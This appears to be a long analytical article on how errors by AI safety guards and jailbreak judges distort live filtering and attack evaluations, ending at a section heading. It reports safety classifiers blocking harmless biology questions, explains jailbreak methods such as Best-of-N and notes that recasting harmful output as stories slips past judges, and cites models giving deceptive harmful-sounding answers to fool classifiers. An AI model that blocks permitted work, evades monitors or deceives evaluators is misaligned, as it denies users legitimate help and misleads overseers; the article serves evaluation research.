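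Another experiment replaced every response with a single blank space, which is harmless whatever the prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16.4% after unsafe ones. The prompt therefore strongly affects what should be a judgment of the response. Safety tests often consist mainly of harmful prompts, while live traffic is mostly harmless, so the same guard may be too likely to flag responses in a test and less likely to flag them in live use.

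Liu and colleagues tried fixes that helped only partly. Temperature scaling divides the raw values for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant T before the guard turns them into probabilities. If T is greater than 1, extreme scores move towards 0.5. This reduced Llama Guard's average ECE on responses from 22.7% to 19.4%. Contextual calibration estimates the guard's default leaning from its scores for an almost empty input, then adjusts for that leaning. It reduced Llama Guard's ECE on prompts from 28.5% to 25.8% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

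Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so it cannot help a guard distinguish safe from unsafe content. With a threshold of 0.5, it also changes no verdicts. An enforcer that has already chosen its threshold from labelled traffic may gain nothing from it. Calibration matters more to an evaluator who averages scores to estimate a rate, or to an operator who sends only uncertain cases to a second model. Calibration also depends on the base rate. In the earlier example, a flag is correct 98% of the time in the test and 4.3% of the time in live use, so no single confidence figure for flagged items could be right in both.

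### Time, context and adaptation

A tester can leave a slow guard running overnight, but users have to wait when the guard filters their requests. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual delay from a guard running on a graphics processor at tens to hundreds of milliseconds per request. In NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, the first layer of checks added about half a second and raised detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%. Further layers brought detection close to 99% with little extra delay.

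An evaluator also has more context because it can run on a finished conversation, while an input filter has to classify a prompt before there is a response. Artificial Analysis notes that operators can often hide the delay of an input check by running it in parallel with the main model.

A live filter also gives attackers feedback, because anyone who can tell whether a message got through can keep changing it until it does. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own document filter against an attacker who knew about the defence, and 97.7% of the planted documents got past it. In an evaluation, the test prompts don't change in response to the guard's verdicts unless someone designs the test that way. A guard's sensitivity may therefore be much higher on a fixed test set than against determined users.

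### Dividing the work between models

Operators can combine a fast model with a slower, more careful one. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers with high recall, which miss little relevant content, though they may also select much that is harmless. Safety Reasoner, the internal model that gpt-oss-safeguard is based on, then checks the selected content against a detailed set of categories.

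Suppose the first classifier catches 99% of the unsafe responses in the million and wrongly selects 5% of the safe ones. It passes 50,940 responses to the second model, of which 990 are unsafe, so the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1.9%. If the second model has the earlier guard's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.98, it flags 891 unsafe and 999 safe responses. Precision rises from 4.3% to 47%, while missed responses increase only from 100 to 109, and the second model processes about 5% of the traffic. This assumes that the two models' errors are independent. If both tend to misclassify the same harmless text, the improvement is smaller.

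OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user does not have to wait for the verdict, but OpenAI can still intervene if the model finds unsafe content. This allows more time for each decision, but the user may see harmful text first. For images and Sora 2, its video generator, OpenAI checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. It often launches a new model with stricter policies and more computing power for safety, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in live use.

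Such a pipeline works only if the first classifier sends the right items to the second. Majhi and colleagues built one with a simple classifier based on word frequencies, followed by a small neural network. Two larger guards that they ran on graphics processors cost about 45 and 80 times as much per request as a simple classifier of this kind. On familiar kinds of jailbreak, the first stage settled 80% of prompts with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar kinds, it confidently classified 72% of the attacks as safe, so the second stage never received them. A first classifier that uses more than word frequencies may do better, but the second stage still can't correct mistakes on prompts it doesn't receive.

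### Recall, over-refusal and delay in current guards

The 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis measures recall (sensitivity), specificity and delay separately. It uses 7,232 prompts from three public datasets to test systems including specialist guards, OpenAI's moderation service and two general models with a classification prompt. About 7% of the 5,083 prompts from ToxicChat are toxic. XSTest, which is designed to expose over-refusal (blocking safe content), has 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts. The third dataset is WildGuard's test set. The headline score is the average of the three F1 scores, weighted equally.

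As expected, Artificial Analysis found that some guards caught more unsafe prompts but blocked more harmless ones, and others did the reverse. It concluded that no single guard is best for every product. The comparison leaves out responses, so it is more useful for choosing an input filter than an evaluator of a system's answers.

Harsh and colleagues' results, which also cover only prompts, show how large the differences can be. The false positive rates below are calculated from their published counts.

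| Guard | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77% | 39% |
| WildGuard 7B | 74% | 41% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 26% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 21% |

Harsh and colleagues treat recall as the most important measure and rank Qwen3Guard first. A live filter with a false positive rate of 46% would be unacceptable in almost any product. However, the measured false positive rates probably overstate how often the guards would block ordinary users. All the safe texts, and 73% of the unsafe ones, came from a collection labelled by Perspective API's toxicity scores. Many of the errors may therefore be cases where a guard and Perspective classify rude language differently, since some guards' policies allow it.

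Artificial Analysis measured delay by timing each guard on 450 prompts, sent one at a time after 20 warm-up requests. It ran the downloadable guards on powerful data-centre graphics processors and tested OpenAI's service over its normal online connection. Operators with weaker hardware or many simultaneous requests are likely to see longer delays.

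## False positives: blocked users and overstated attack success

In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged 20 harmless answers as harmful. These false positives were counted as successful attacks, which inflated the attack success rate. If Llama Guard 3 had been running as a live filter, the same errors would have blocked those answers from reaching users.

An operator who sees only the filter's log would think all 65 flagged responses were unsafe, and a researcher who sees only the test score would think the attack was stronger than it was. The live filter's mistakes are somewhat easier to discover because a blocked user may complain, while a miscounted test response stays in the results until somebody rereads it.

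### A test judge as a live filter

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) divides a defence into a definition of unsafe output and a mechanism that enforces it. If a benchmark scores responses with a known classifier, an operator can adopt that classifier as the definition and reject whatever it flags. Kim and colleagues found that simple output filters of this kind nearly solve the benchmarks of the time, in some cases reducing toxicity by more than 90%.

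The HarmBench classifier did badly as an output filter on ordinary question answering. It rejected 64.3% of the outputs, and F1, which measures how closely answers match reference answers, fell from 51.7 to 16.8. If every rejected answer scored zero and the rest still averaged 51.7, F1 would fall to about 18.5, so the rejections explain nearly all of the loss.

This classifier may have failed because it checks an answer against a harmful behaviour, and an ordinary question doesn't come with one. Testing on HarmBench would barely reveal this problem, because its requests are harmful and it contains little ordinary text for a judge to flag by mistake.

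### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model says that Anthropic put coverage ahead of precision in order to launch sooner. Separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the extraction of a model's abilities to train a competitor. When a classifier triggers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic argued at launch that this fallback is much better for the user than a refusal. According to the *System Card*, however, flagged requests from developers who call the model from their own software are blocked unless the developers set up a fallback.

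Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the extra strictness a "safety margin". The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. This strictness improves scores on tests made up of harmful requests. One of Anthropic's outside partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Such a test contains no harmless requests, so it cannot measure how many of them the classifiers block.

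At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure differs from a false positive rate because it includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of requests. Since most sessions are presumably harmless, it still implies that the classifiers interrupt at most roughly 5% of harmless sessions. But the average can hide large differences between users. If 2% of users work in biology and every one of their sessions triggers a classifier, those users add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

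People in the affected fields complained within hours. According to IlSoftware.it's Italian news report *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work such as incident response and basic forensics.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an anonymous outsider in June, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

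| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

The classifiers blocked 36% of the questions overall, but that rate depends entirely on the mix of subjects and doesn't measure how often they block questions in typical use. The tester also expected some virology questions to trigger the classifiers. The high-school biology result is more informative, even with only 15 questions. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes.

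That block probably resulted from the policy rather than a classifier error. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The question about giraffes was harmless, so the block was a false positive, but a classifier that followed the same policy more accurately would have blocked the question too.

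The filters also lowered Fable 5's benchmark scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% where the safeguards intervened. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to it. The combined score of 22.0% implies that about 15% of the tasks were diverted. False positives can therefore make a benchmark understate a model's ability, although the lower score fairly describes what the public can use.

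One of the safeguards, which covered work on building competing frontier models, at first weakened answers without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reversed the policy after a major backlash from researchers and developers. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now calls this the wrong tradeoff. Hiding a safeguard also makes its error rate hard to check, because users cannot report a false positive they never see.

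### Later changes to the Fable classifiers

The first major update to Fable 5's classifiers made them flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to take it offline. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the model returned with it on 1 July.

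In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, to describe harmless uses in detail, then made new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model. Anthropic has not published the original fallback rate. If a classifier had blocked every question in some subject, an 85% cut would still leave about one in seven blocked.

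Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says in one place that the new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and in another that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, which is a different quantity. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. That change would reduce interventions even if the classifier were no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

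Anthropic's use of the term "false positive" also varies. In August, it counted very low-risk requests inside the safety margin as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines them as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, and adds that a wider margin will continue to stop some benign uses. Under the second definition, a company can lower its false positive count by expanding the set of uses it intends to block, even if the classifier still blocks the same requests. The card also says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

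Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* shows how one flag can affect more than one answer. Once a flag moves the conversation to the Opus model, the conversation stays there. If the user switches back, the original request may trigger the classifier again because it is still part of the conversation. The classifier checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can also trigger it.

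A false positive can also cost the customer money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and model-development classifiers block before any output. It says these categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September, but it does not give the rates. It does not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the classifiers' interventions.

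### Judges in attack tests

The cost to an evaluator is harder to see, and measuring it takes a large number of human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper from March, collected more than 6,000. The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B. They used five attack settings:

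- Direct prompting asks for the harmful content plainly, and repeats the request to get several responses.
- GCG is the automated search that Wan and colleagues also used.
- GCG-REINFORCE is a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N samples many responses to slightly altered copies of a request and picks the one that a judge considers most likely to be harmful.

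A judge called StrongREJECT first scored all the responses, and people then labelled only those it flagged, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. They reviewed 90 of the labels from outside workers and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

They then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other judges: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The comparison used 2,746 responses, split equally between harmful and harmless for each model-attack pair, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

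The judges did little better than that. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the combination of model and attack. On responses to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for the larger Gemma. Changing the threshold would not have made JailJudge reliable. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, where 0.5 is random guessing.

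These results, in which the judges are wrong about half the time, apply only to a selected set of responses. StrongREJECT had removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals, and the researchers then balanced what remained. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are obvious refusals and 100 look harmful enough for StrongREJECT to flag. A judge that classifies all 900 refusals and 55 of the other 100 responses correctly has an accuracy of 95.5% on the full set but 55% on the selected one. The selection also lowers AUROC, because a judge that tends to agree with StrongREJECT will give most of the remaining responses similarly high scores.

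An attack success rate counts flagged responses, so the selected responses are still the ones that matter for it. The study is therefore good evidence of how often StrongREJECT's flags are correct. It doesn't measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it passed. It also doesn't measure the other judges' precision in normal use, where each would evaluate all the responses and produce its own flags.

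The paper's description of its data contains errors. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another, and only the first matches the sum of its two batches. It also reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the percentages or the two groups are swapped. Depending on which, StrongREJECT's flags were correct either 22% or 78% of the time. The lower figure seems more likely, since the paper also says that each step up the scale from harmless to harmful had fewer responses.

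### When the best attack becomes the weakest

To correct an attack success rate for false positives, the researchers multiplied it by the judge's precision:

corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after correction for the judge's false positives. For example, suppose the judge flags attack A as successful on 80% of requests, and 30% of those flags are right. The corrected rate is 24%. If it flags attack B as successful on 60% of requests, and 60% of those flags are right, the corrected rate is 36%. Applying one average precision to both attacks would leave A in first place, so the correction needs a separate precision estimate for each attack and each model.

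The correction removes false successes but does not add the harmful responses that the judge missed, so it can make an attack look too weak. It may also correct too much for attacks that sample many responses. Precision is the chance that a single flag is right, but a request counts as a success if any of its responses is flagged. If ten responses to one request are flagged, the chance that at least one is truly harmful may be much higher than the precision. Best-of-N's fall from first to last is a strong reason to doubt the reported ranking, but the corrected ranking is uncertain too.

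### Many tries, one false success

Best-of-N is especially exposed to false positives because it can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. Suppose a model never complies, and the judge wrongly flags each harmless response with probability f. The chance that it passes one response is 1 − f. If the errors are independent, the chance that it passes all N responses is (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false success is

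1 − (1 − f)^N

| Attempts (N) | f = 0.001 | f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would be excellent by the standards of most published guards. Even so, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have a 63% chance of being credited with breaking a model that never gave a harmful response. So an attack with 1,000 tries will look stronger than an attack with one, even if both are useless. A fair comparison has to give every attack the same number of tries or correct for the difference.

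In practice, a judge's errors are not independent, because responses to the same request are often similar. The judge may flag nearly all of them or none, so false successes cluster on a few requests. Attacks that use a judge's verdicts to guide their search, such as GCG-REINFORCE, can produce more false successes than the formula predicts, because they may move towards responses that the judge wrongly flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear rise in human-rated harm as attacks progressed. This is only weak evidence that attacks exploit the judge's errors, because humans labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, and many of those were harmful from the start.

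The same arithmetic applies to a live filter. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests would interrupt about 5% of 50-request sessions, so a low rate per request can still lead to frequent complaints from people who work in long sessions. In practice, the interruptions would again be concentrated, this time among users whose work is close to a restricted topic.

The researchers address this by collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is right rises to 71% with five flags and 92% with ten. For attacks such as Best-of-N, a single flag was very weak evidence that the model had complied.

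More flags are stronger evidence of a successful attack only if some of the responses might be harmful. If the model always refuses a request, every flag on its responses is false. With a false positive rate of f = 0.001, the chance of three or more false flags is about 8% in 1,000 attempts, but over 99% in 10,000. A tester who requires a minimum number of flags must therefore raise that minimum as the number of attempts grows, or have people read the flagged responses.

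The researchers also offer ReliableBench, a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests whose responses the judges labelled most accurately. Average accuracy rises to 70% on these requests. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the judges' accuracy on the same data. A benchmark limited to easily judged requests also leaves out harms that are difficult to recognise.

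### Harmful-sounding answers that are useless

Some flagged responses look like successful attacks but would not help anyone do harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites several studies of this problem. Mei and colleagues (2024) and Yan and colleagues (2025) found that many supposed jailbreaks produced instructions that were invented or useless in practice, and that judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic dishonesty can undermine AI safety evaluations of frontier LLMs*, describe models that respond to harmful requests with deceptive answers that sound dangerous enough to fool safety classifiers, so the attack appears to have worked.

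Whether a flag on a fake poison recipe is a false positive depends on the policy. The flag is correct under HarmBench's criterion, which counts any clear attempt to comply as a success, but wrong under a policy that forbids only practical assistance. A paper that uses HarmBench's criterion and describes the result as real-world danger will overstate the threat.

Blocking these answers in a live filter does little harm. The person who asked for the recipe had no legitimate use for it, and the filter would have to establish that the instructions don't work before it could safely let them through. Measuring practical danger requires that check, which may take an expert in chemistry or computer security. The labellers in the March study did not check this, because they used much the same criterion as HarmBench. The corrected success rates may therefore still include attacks that produced nothing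 an attacker could use.

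## False negatives: missed harm and falsely clean test results

If one guard both scores a test and runs the live filter, the harm it misses in the test will usually get past the filter too. Suppose a chatbot sometimes explains how to commit fraud, and the guard flags the explanation in plain prose but misses it in a short story's dialogue. The tester then counts these stories as safe before launch, so the developer has no reason to stop the chatbot from writing them, and the filter lets them through after launch. A different model in either role might have caught them.

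Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. In the test results, a harmful response that the guard misses looks the same as a safe one, and a user who wanted the fraud instructions is unlikely to report them.

### The same content told as a story

Eiras and colleagues tested how much a judge's misses depend on writing style. They took 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests with human labels, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as news and as a story. To check that the rewriting had not changed the harm, a person without access to the original labels labelled the new versions. The two sets of labels agreed at least 99% of the time in every style.

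The table shows each judge's false negative rate, the share of unsafe responses it called safe.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The story style raised the false negative rate by 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. (The paper's text gives WildGuard's increase as 0.12, but its table shows that 0.12 is the final rate.) With only 50 unsafe responses, each response changes the rate by 0.02, so WildGuard's increase comes from five responses and is less certain than HarmBench's, which comes from twelve. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more unsafe responses when they were written as stories, but it wrongly flagged more of the safe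 ones.

The other three judges flagged fewer of both the safe and the unsafe stories. As a result, the HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the 100 original responses but only 39 of the stories, although each set contained 50 unsafe responses. A tester using its attack success rate to compare a system that answers plainly with one that answers in stories would wrongly conclude that the second was much safer. Accuracy can hide this problem. WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, while the number of unsafe responses it missed rose from one to six.

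The original rates may also be too favourable, because some judges may have been trained on this or very similar data. Eiras and colleagues found that deliberate changes to the output could defeat some judges completely.

### New kinds of harm

A guard can miss harm because its policy doesn't cover that harm or because the model fails to recognise it. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, found that ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains some of its misses. Both guards had lower false positive rates than the average general-purpose model in the test, so an operator who chose a guard by that rate alone could easily pick one that misses a lot of harm.

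High scores on public tests can also be misleading. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Most of the new prompts were supposed to be flagged, so the lower figure mainly reflects misses. However, some of the labels are debatable. One prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a reasonable policy might allow that question. The new set is also small and focuses on attack styles that Young expected to work.

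AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, create harms that general safety policies rarely mention. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 857 excerpts from simulated conversations, 528 of which ended in an unsafe response. The harms included familiar ones, such as hate speech, and four that concern the relationship itself: disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. Each guard ran once with its own policy and once with a policy written for companions. The table shows the share of unsafe responses each guard flagged, calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

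| Guard | Own policy | Companion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 47% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 36% | 46% |

The companion policy helped only gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained to apply whatever policy it receives. Adding the missing rules made detection worse for the other two models. Neither correctly named any of the four relationship harms with the companion policy, though they may have flagged some of those responses under another heading. After Liao and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 further on 16,846 examples from the same benchmark, it flagged 74% of the unsafe responses. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, assigned the labels, and it agreed closely with human annotators in a separate check.

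### Long conversations and long texts

Many safety tests send one prompt and score one answer. In the companion study, another language model played the user and pushed the companion towards a particular harm. Averaged over ten chat models, 9.8% of conversations with one reply were unsafe, and 28.1% of those with seven. Of the unsafe seven-reply conversations, 84% were still safe after the first reply, and 16% were still safe after the fifth. A single-turn test would miss most of this harm, even with a perfect guard.

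Length also makes the guards themselves less accurate. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short safe or unsafe passages inside harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. Across 15 guards and guard settings, sensitivity fell by an average of 50 percentage points. It fell from 66% to under 15% for Llama Guard 3 and from 88% to 33% for Qwen3Guard in strict mode, but only from 84% to 69% for gpt-oss-safeguard, so such large declines on long text are not inevitable.

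To find the cause, the researchers also made texts of the same lengths by repeating the unsafe passage. Average sensitivity then fell only from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% with harmless filler. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution by the harmless text. Measurements inside six guards support this explanation. As the harmless text grew, the weight of the unsafe passage in each model's decision fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

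Specificity rose by only 1.3 points on average. If users began having longer conversations, an operator would therefore see few extra complaints about blocked answers, even though the filter was missing much more harm.

Splitting a long text into pieces and checking each one reduces dilution. With settings adjusted for length, this improved the average score of six guards by 22% across five benchmarks. However, each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 28% of harmless texts split into 16 pieces.

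Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives guards another kind of long text to judge. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards and found that this reasoning was harder for them to judge than prompts or final responses.

### Agents

An AI agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. It might read a configuration file, install a package and contact a server, and in doing so send a password to an attacker. In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave several guards complete records of an agent's work on tasks from a benchmark of harmful agent behaviour. The counts below are for an agent running on GPT-5.5 and are calculated from the published scores.

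| Model | Unsafe runs flagged, of 195 | Safe runs flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, a general model | 166 | 39 |
| Llama Guard, trained on agent records | 181 | 32 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, trained on agent records | 178 | 26 |

A tester who used either standard guard would report that this agent almost never acted unsafely, though about three quarters of its runs were unsafe. Training on agent records removed most of the misses, so the cause was probably the guards' original training data rather than a limit of such models. The trained guards also flagged 38% to 47% of the safe runs. Those runs came from tasks designed to elicit harm, and ordinary work would probably trigger fewer false alarms, but an operator would need to measure this before using either guard as a filter.

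Agents can also cause harm by leaving something out. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that added a "remember me" option to a website's login. Its code passed the tests and no single action broke a rule, but the agent never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could stay valid for too long. In a set of coding tasks, 57% of the working solutions from one model, GLM-5.3, left out a required safety step, while 30% involved a forbidden action. The researchers then asked 14 models to list the missing steps in other agent records, and the best model found only 49%.

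### Why live logs hide misses

People who check a live filter usually read what it flagged, because those items are few and already in a queue. They learn how many flags are correct but nothing about the harm the filter let through.

Medical researchers call the resulting error partial verification bias. It arises when only some patients receive the gold standard, the most reliable test available. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that giving the gold standard only to patients with a positive first test makes the first test look more sensitive and less specific than it is.

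Suppose a filter reads 10,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe, and reviewers read everything it flags.

| | Flagged and reviewed | Passed and never reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 60 | 40 |
| Truly safe | 40 | 9,860 |

The reviewers find 60 unsafe responses, all of which the filter flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 60%. They also find 40 safe responses, all flagged, so its specificity appears to be 0% when it is really 99.6%. Only the precision estimate, 60%, is correct. If the filter got worse and caught just 30 of the 100 unsafe responses, its apparent sensitivity would still be 100%, and harm would appear from the log to have halved.

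Checking a few of the items a classifier passed helps, but the resulting estimate can be unstable. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have the disease. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. But if the same rate of missed disease holds across all 400 normal scans, they contain about 50 missed cases. The same scaling gives about 67 detected cases among the 100 abnormal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. If the 40 biopsies had found two missed cases, the estimate would have been 77%, and with one it would have been 87%. An operator who finds only one or two misses in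 a small sample of allowed traffic faces the same uncertainty.

The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, so outsiders can measure how much harm it misses. It uses image classifiers and human moderators instead of a language-model guard. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 posts that the service had labelled as harmful and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They then read 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones, of which the service had labelled only 6. That is a sensitivity of 22%, although with so few harmful posts the true figure could plausibly be from about 11% to 41%. None of the harmful posts in categories that depend on human moderators, such as threats and rudeness, had a label. Moderators usually see only posts that users report or that the system flags.

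The team also looked for unlabelled images similar to ones that Bluesky had labelled, and found 36 harmful posts that the service had missed. They ran these through a reconstruction of Bluesky's image filter. In 22 cases, a relevant score was just below the threshold, so a lower threshold could catch them. In the other 14, the classifier gave a high score to a category that none of the filter's rules used, so catching them would require a new rule.

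A test also misses false negatives if people label only the flagged responses, as they did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. MLCommons avoided this problem in its early benchmark by having people label passed responses too.

### When an imperfect filter is good enough

Defenders of a guard that misses a lot of harm can reply that it only needs to reduce harm, because it works alongside refusal training, limits on what the system can do, and human oversight. Some results support them. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that ToolSafe, a guard that checks each step before the agent takes it, reduced harmful actions by 65% on average. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guard corrected only 19.9% of agents' failures, but a guard like that is still worth having because its false positive rate was just 0.5%, so it disrupts users very little.

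How much a guard adds depends on whether it catches what the other layers miss. Suppose refusal training stops 90 of 100 harmful requests, and the guard catches 80% of harmful responses on average. If it also catches 80% of the responses to the remaining 10 requests, 2 reach users. But if those 10 requests got past the refusal training because they asked for stories, and the guard catches only 30% of harmful stories, 7 reach users.

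*OSGuard* (2026) found a similar problem with agents that operate a computer. Without a guard, the agent completed 37.8% of its tasks unsafely. The best guard judged single actions with 79.9% accuracy on one part of the benchmark, but adding it to the agent reduced unsafe completions only modestly. The hazards that misled the agent were apparently also hard for the guard to recognise.

Layers that do not need to recognise harm avoid this problem. An agent without access to the company's passwords cannot leak them, whatever the guard misses. Layers that depend on recognition work best when they make different mistakes. In the pipeline that Majhi and colleagues built, the errors of a simple word-based classifier and a small neural network overlapped by only 23% on familiar jailbreaks. That difference did not help with the unfamiliar attacks that never reached the second stage.

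How much a given miss rate matters also depends on the type of harm. Stopping 60% of insults makes a service noticeably more pleasant, but the same rate may achieve little against attempts to get instructions for a weapon if the attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

Even where the reply holds, it defends only using the guard as a filter. A filter that stops 60% of harmful responses prevents that harm whether or not anyone knows the figure, but a test that detects only 60% of them will understate the harm unless false positives make up the difference. A tester who doesn't know the detection rate can't correct for it. If the operator then takes the low result as a reason to cut human review or give an agent more access, the guard's misses will have weakened the layers meant to compensate for them.

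## Evaluator bias: systematic error in what counts as unsafe

A tester who knows a guard's average detection rate can correct a test result only if that rate holds for every kind of content in the test. But guards are more accurate on some languages, styles and topics than on others. When a guard's mistakes on one kind of content are either mostly false alarms or mostly misses, the guard has an evaluator bias.

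### Bias, random error and policy disagreement

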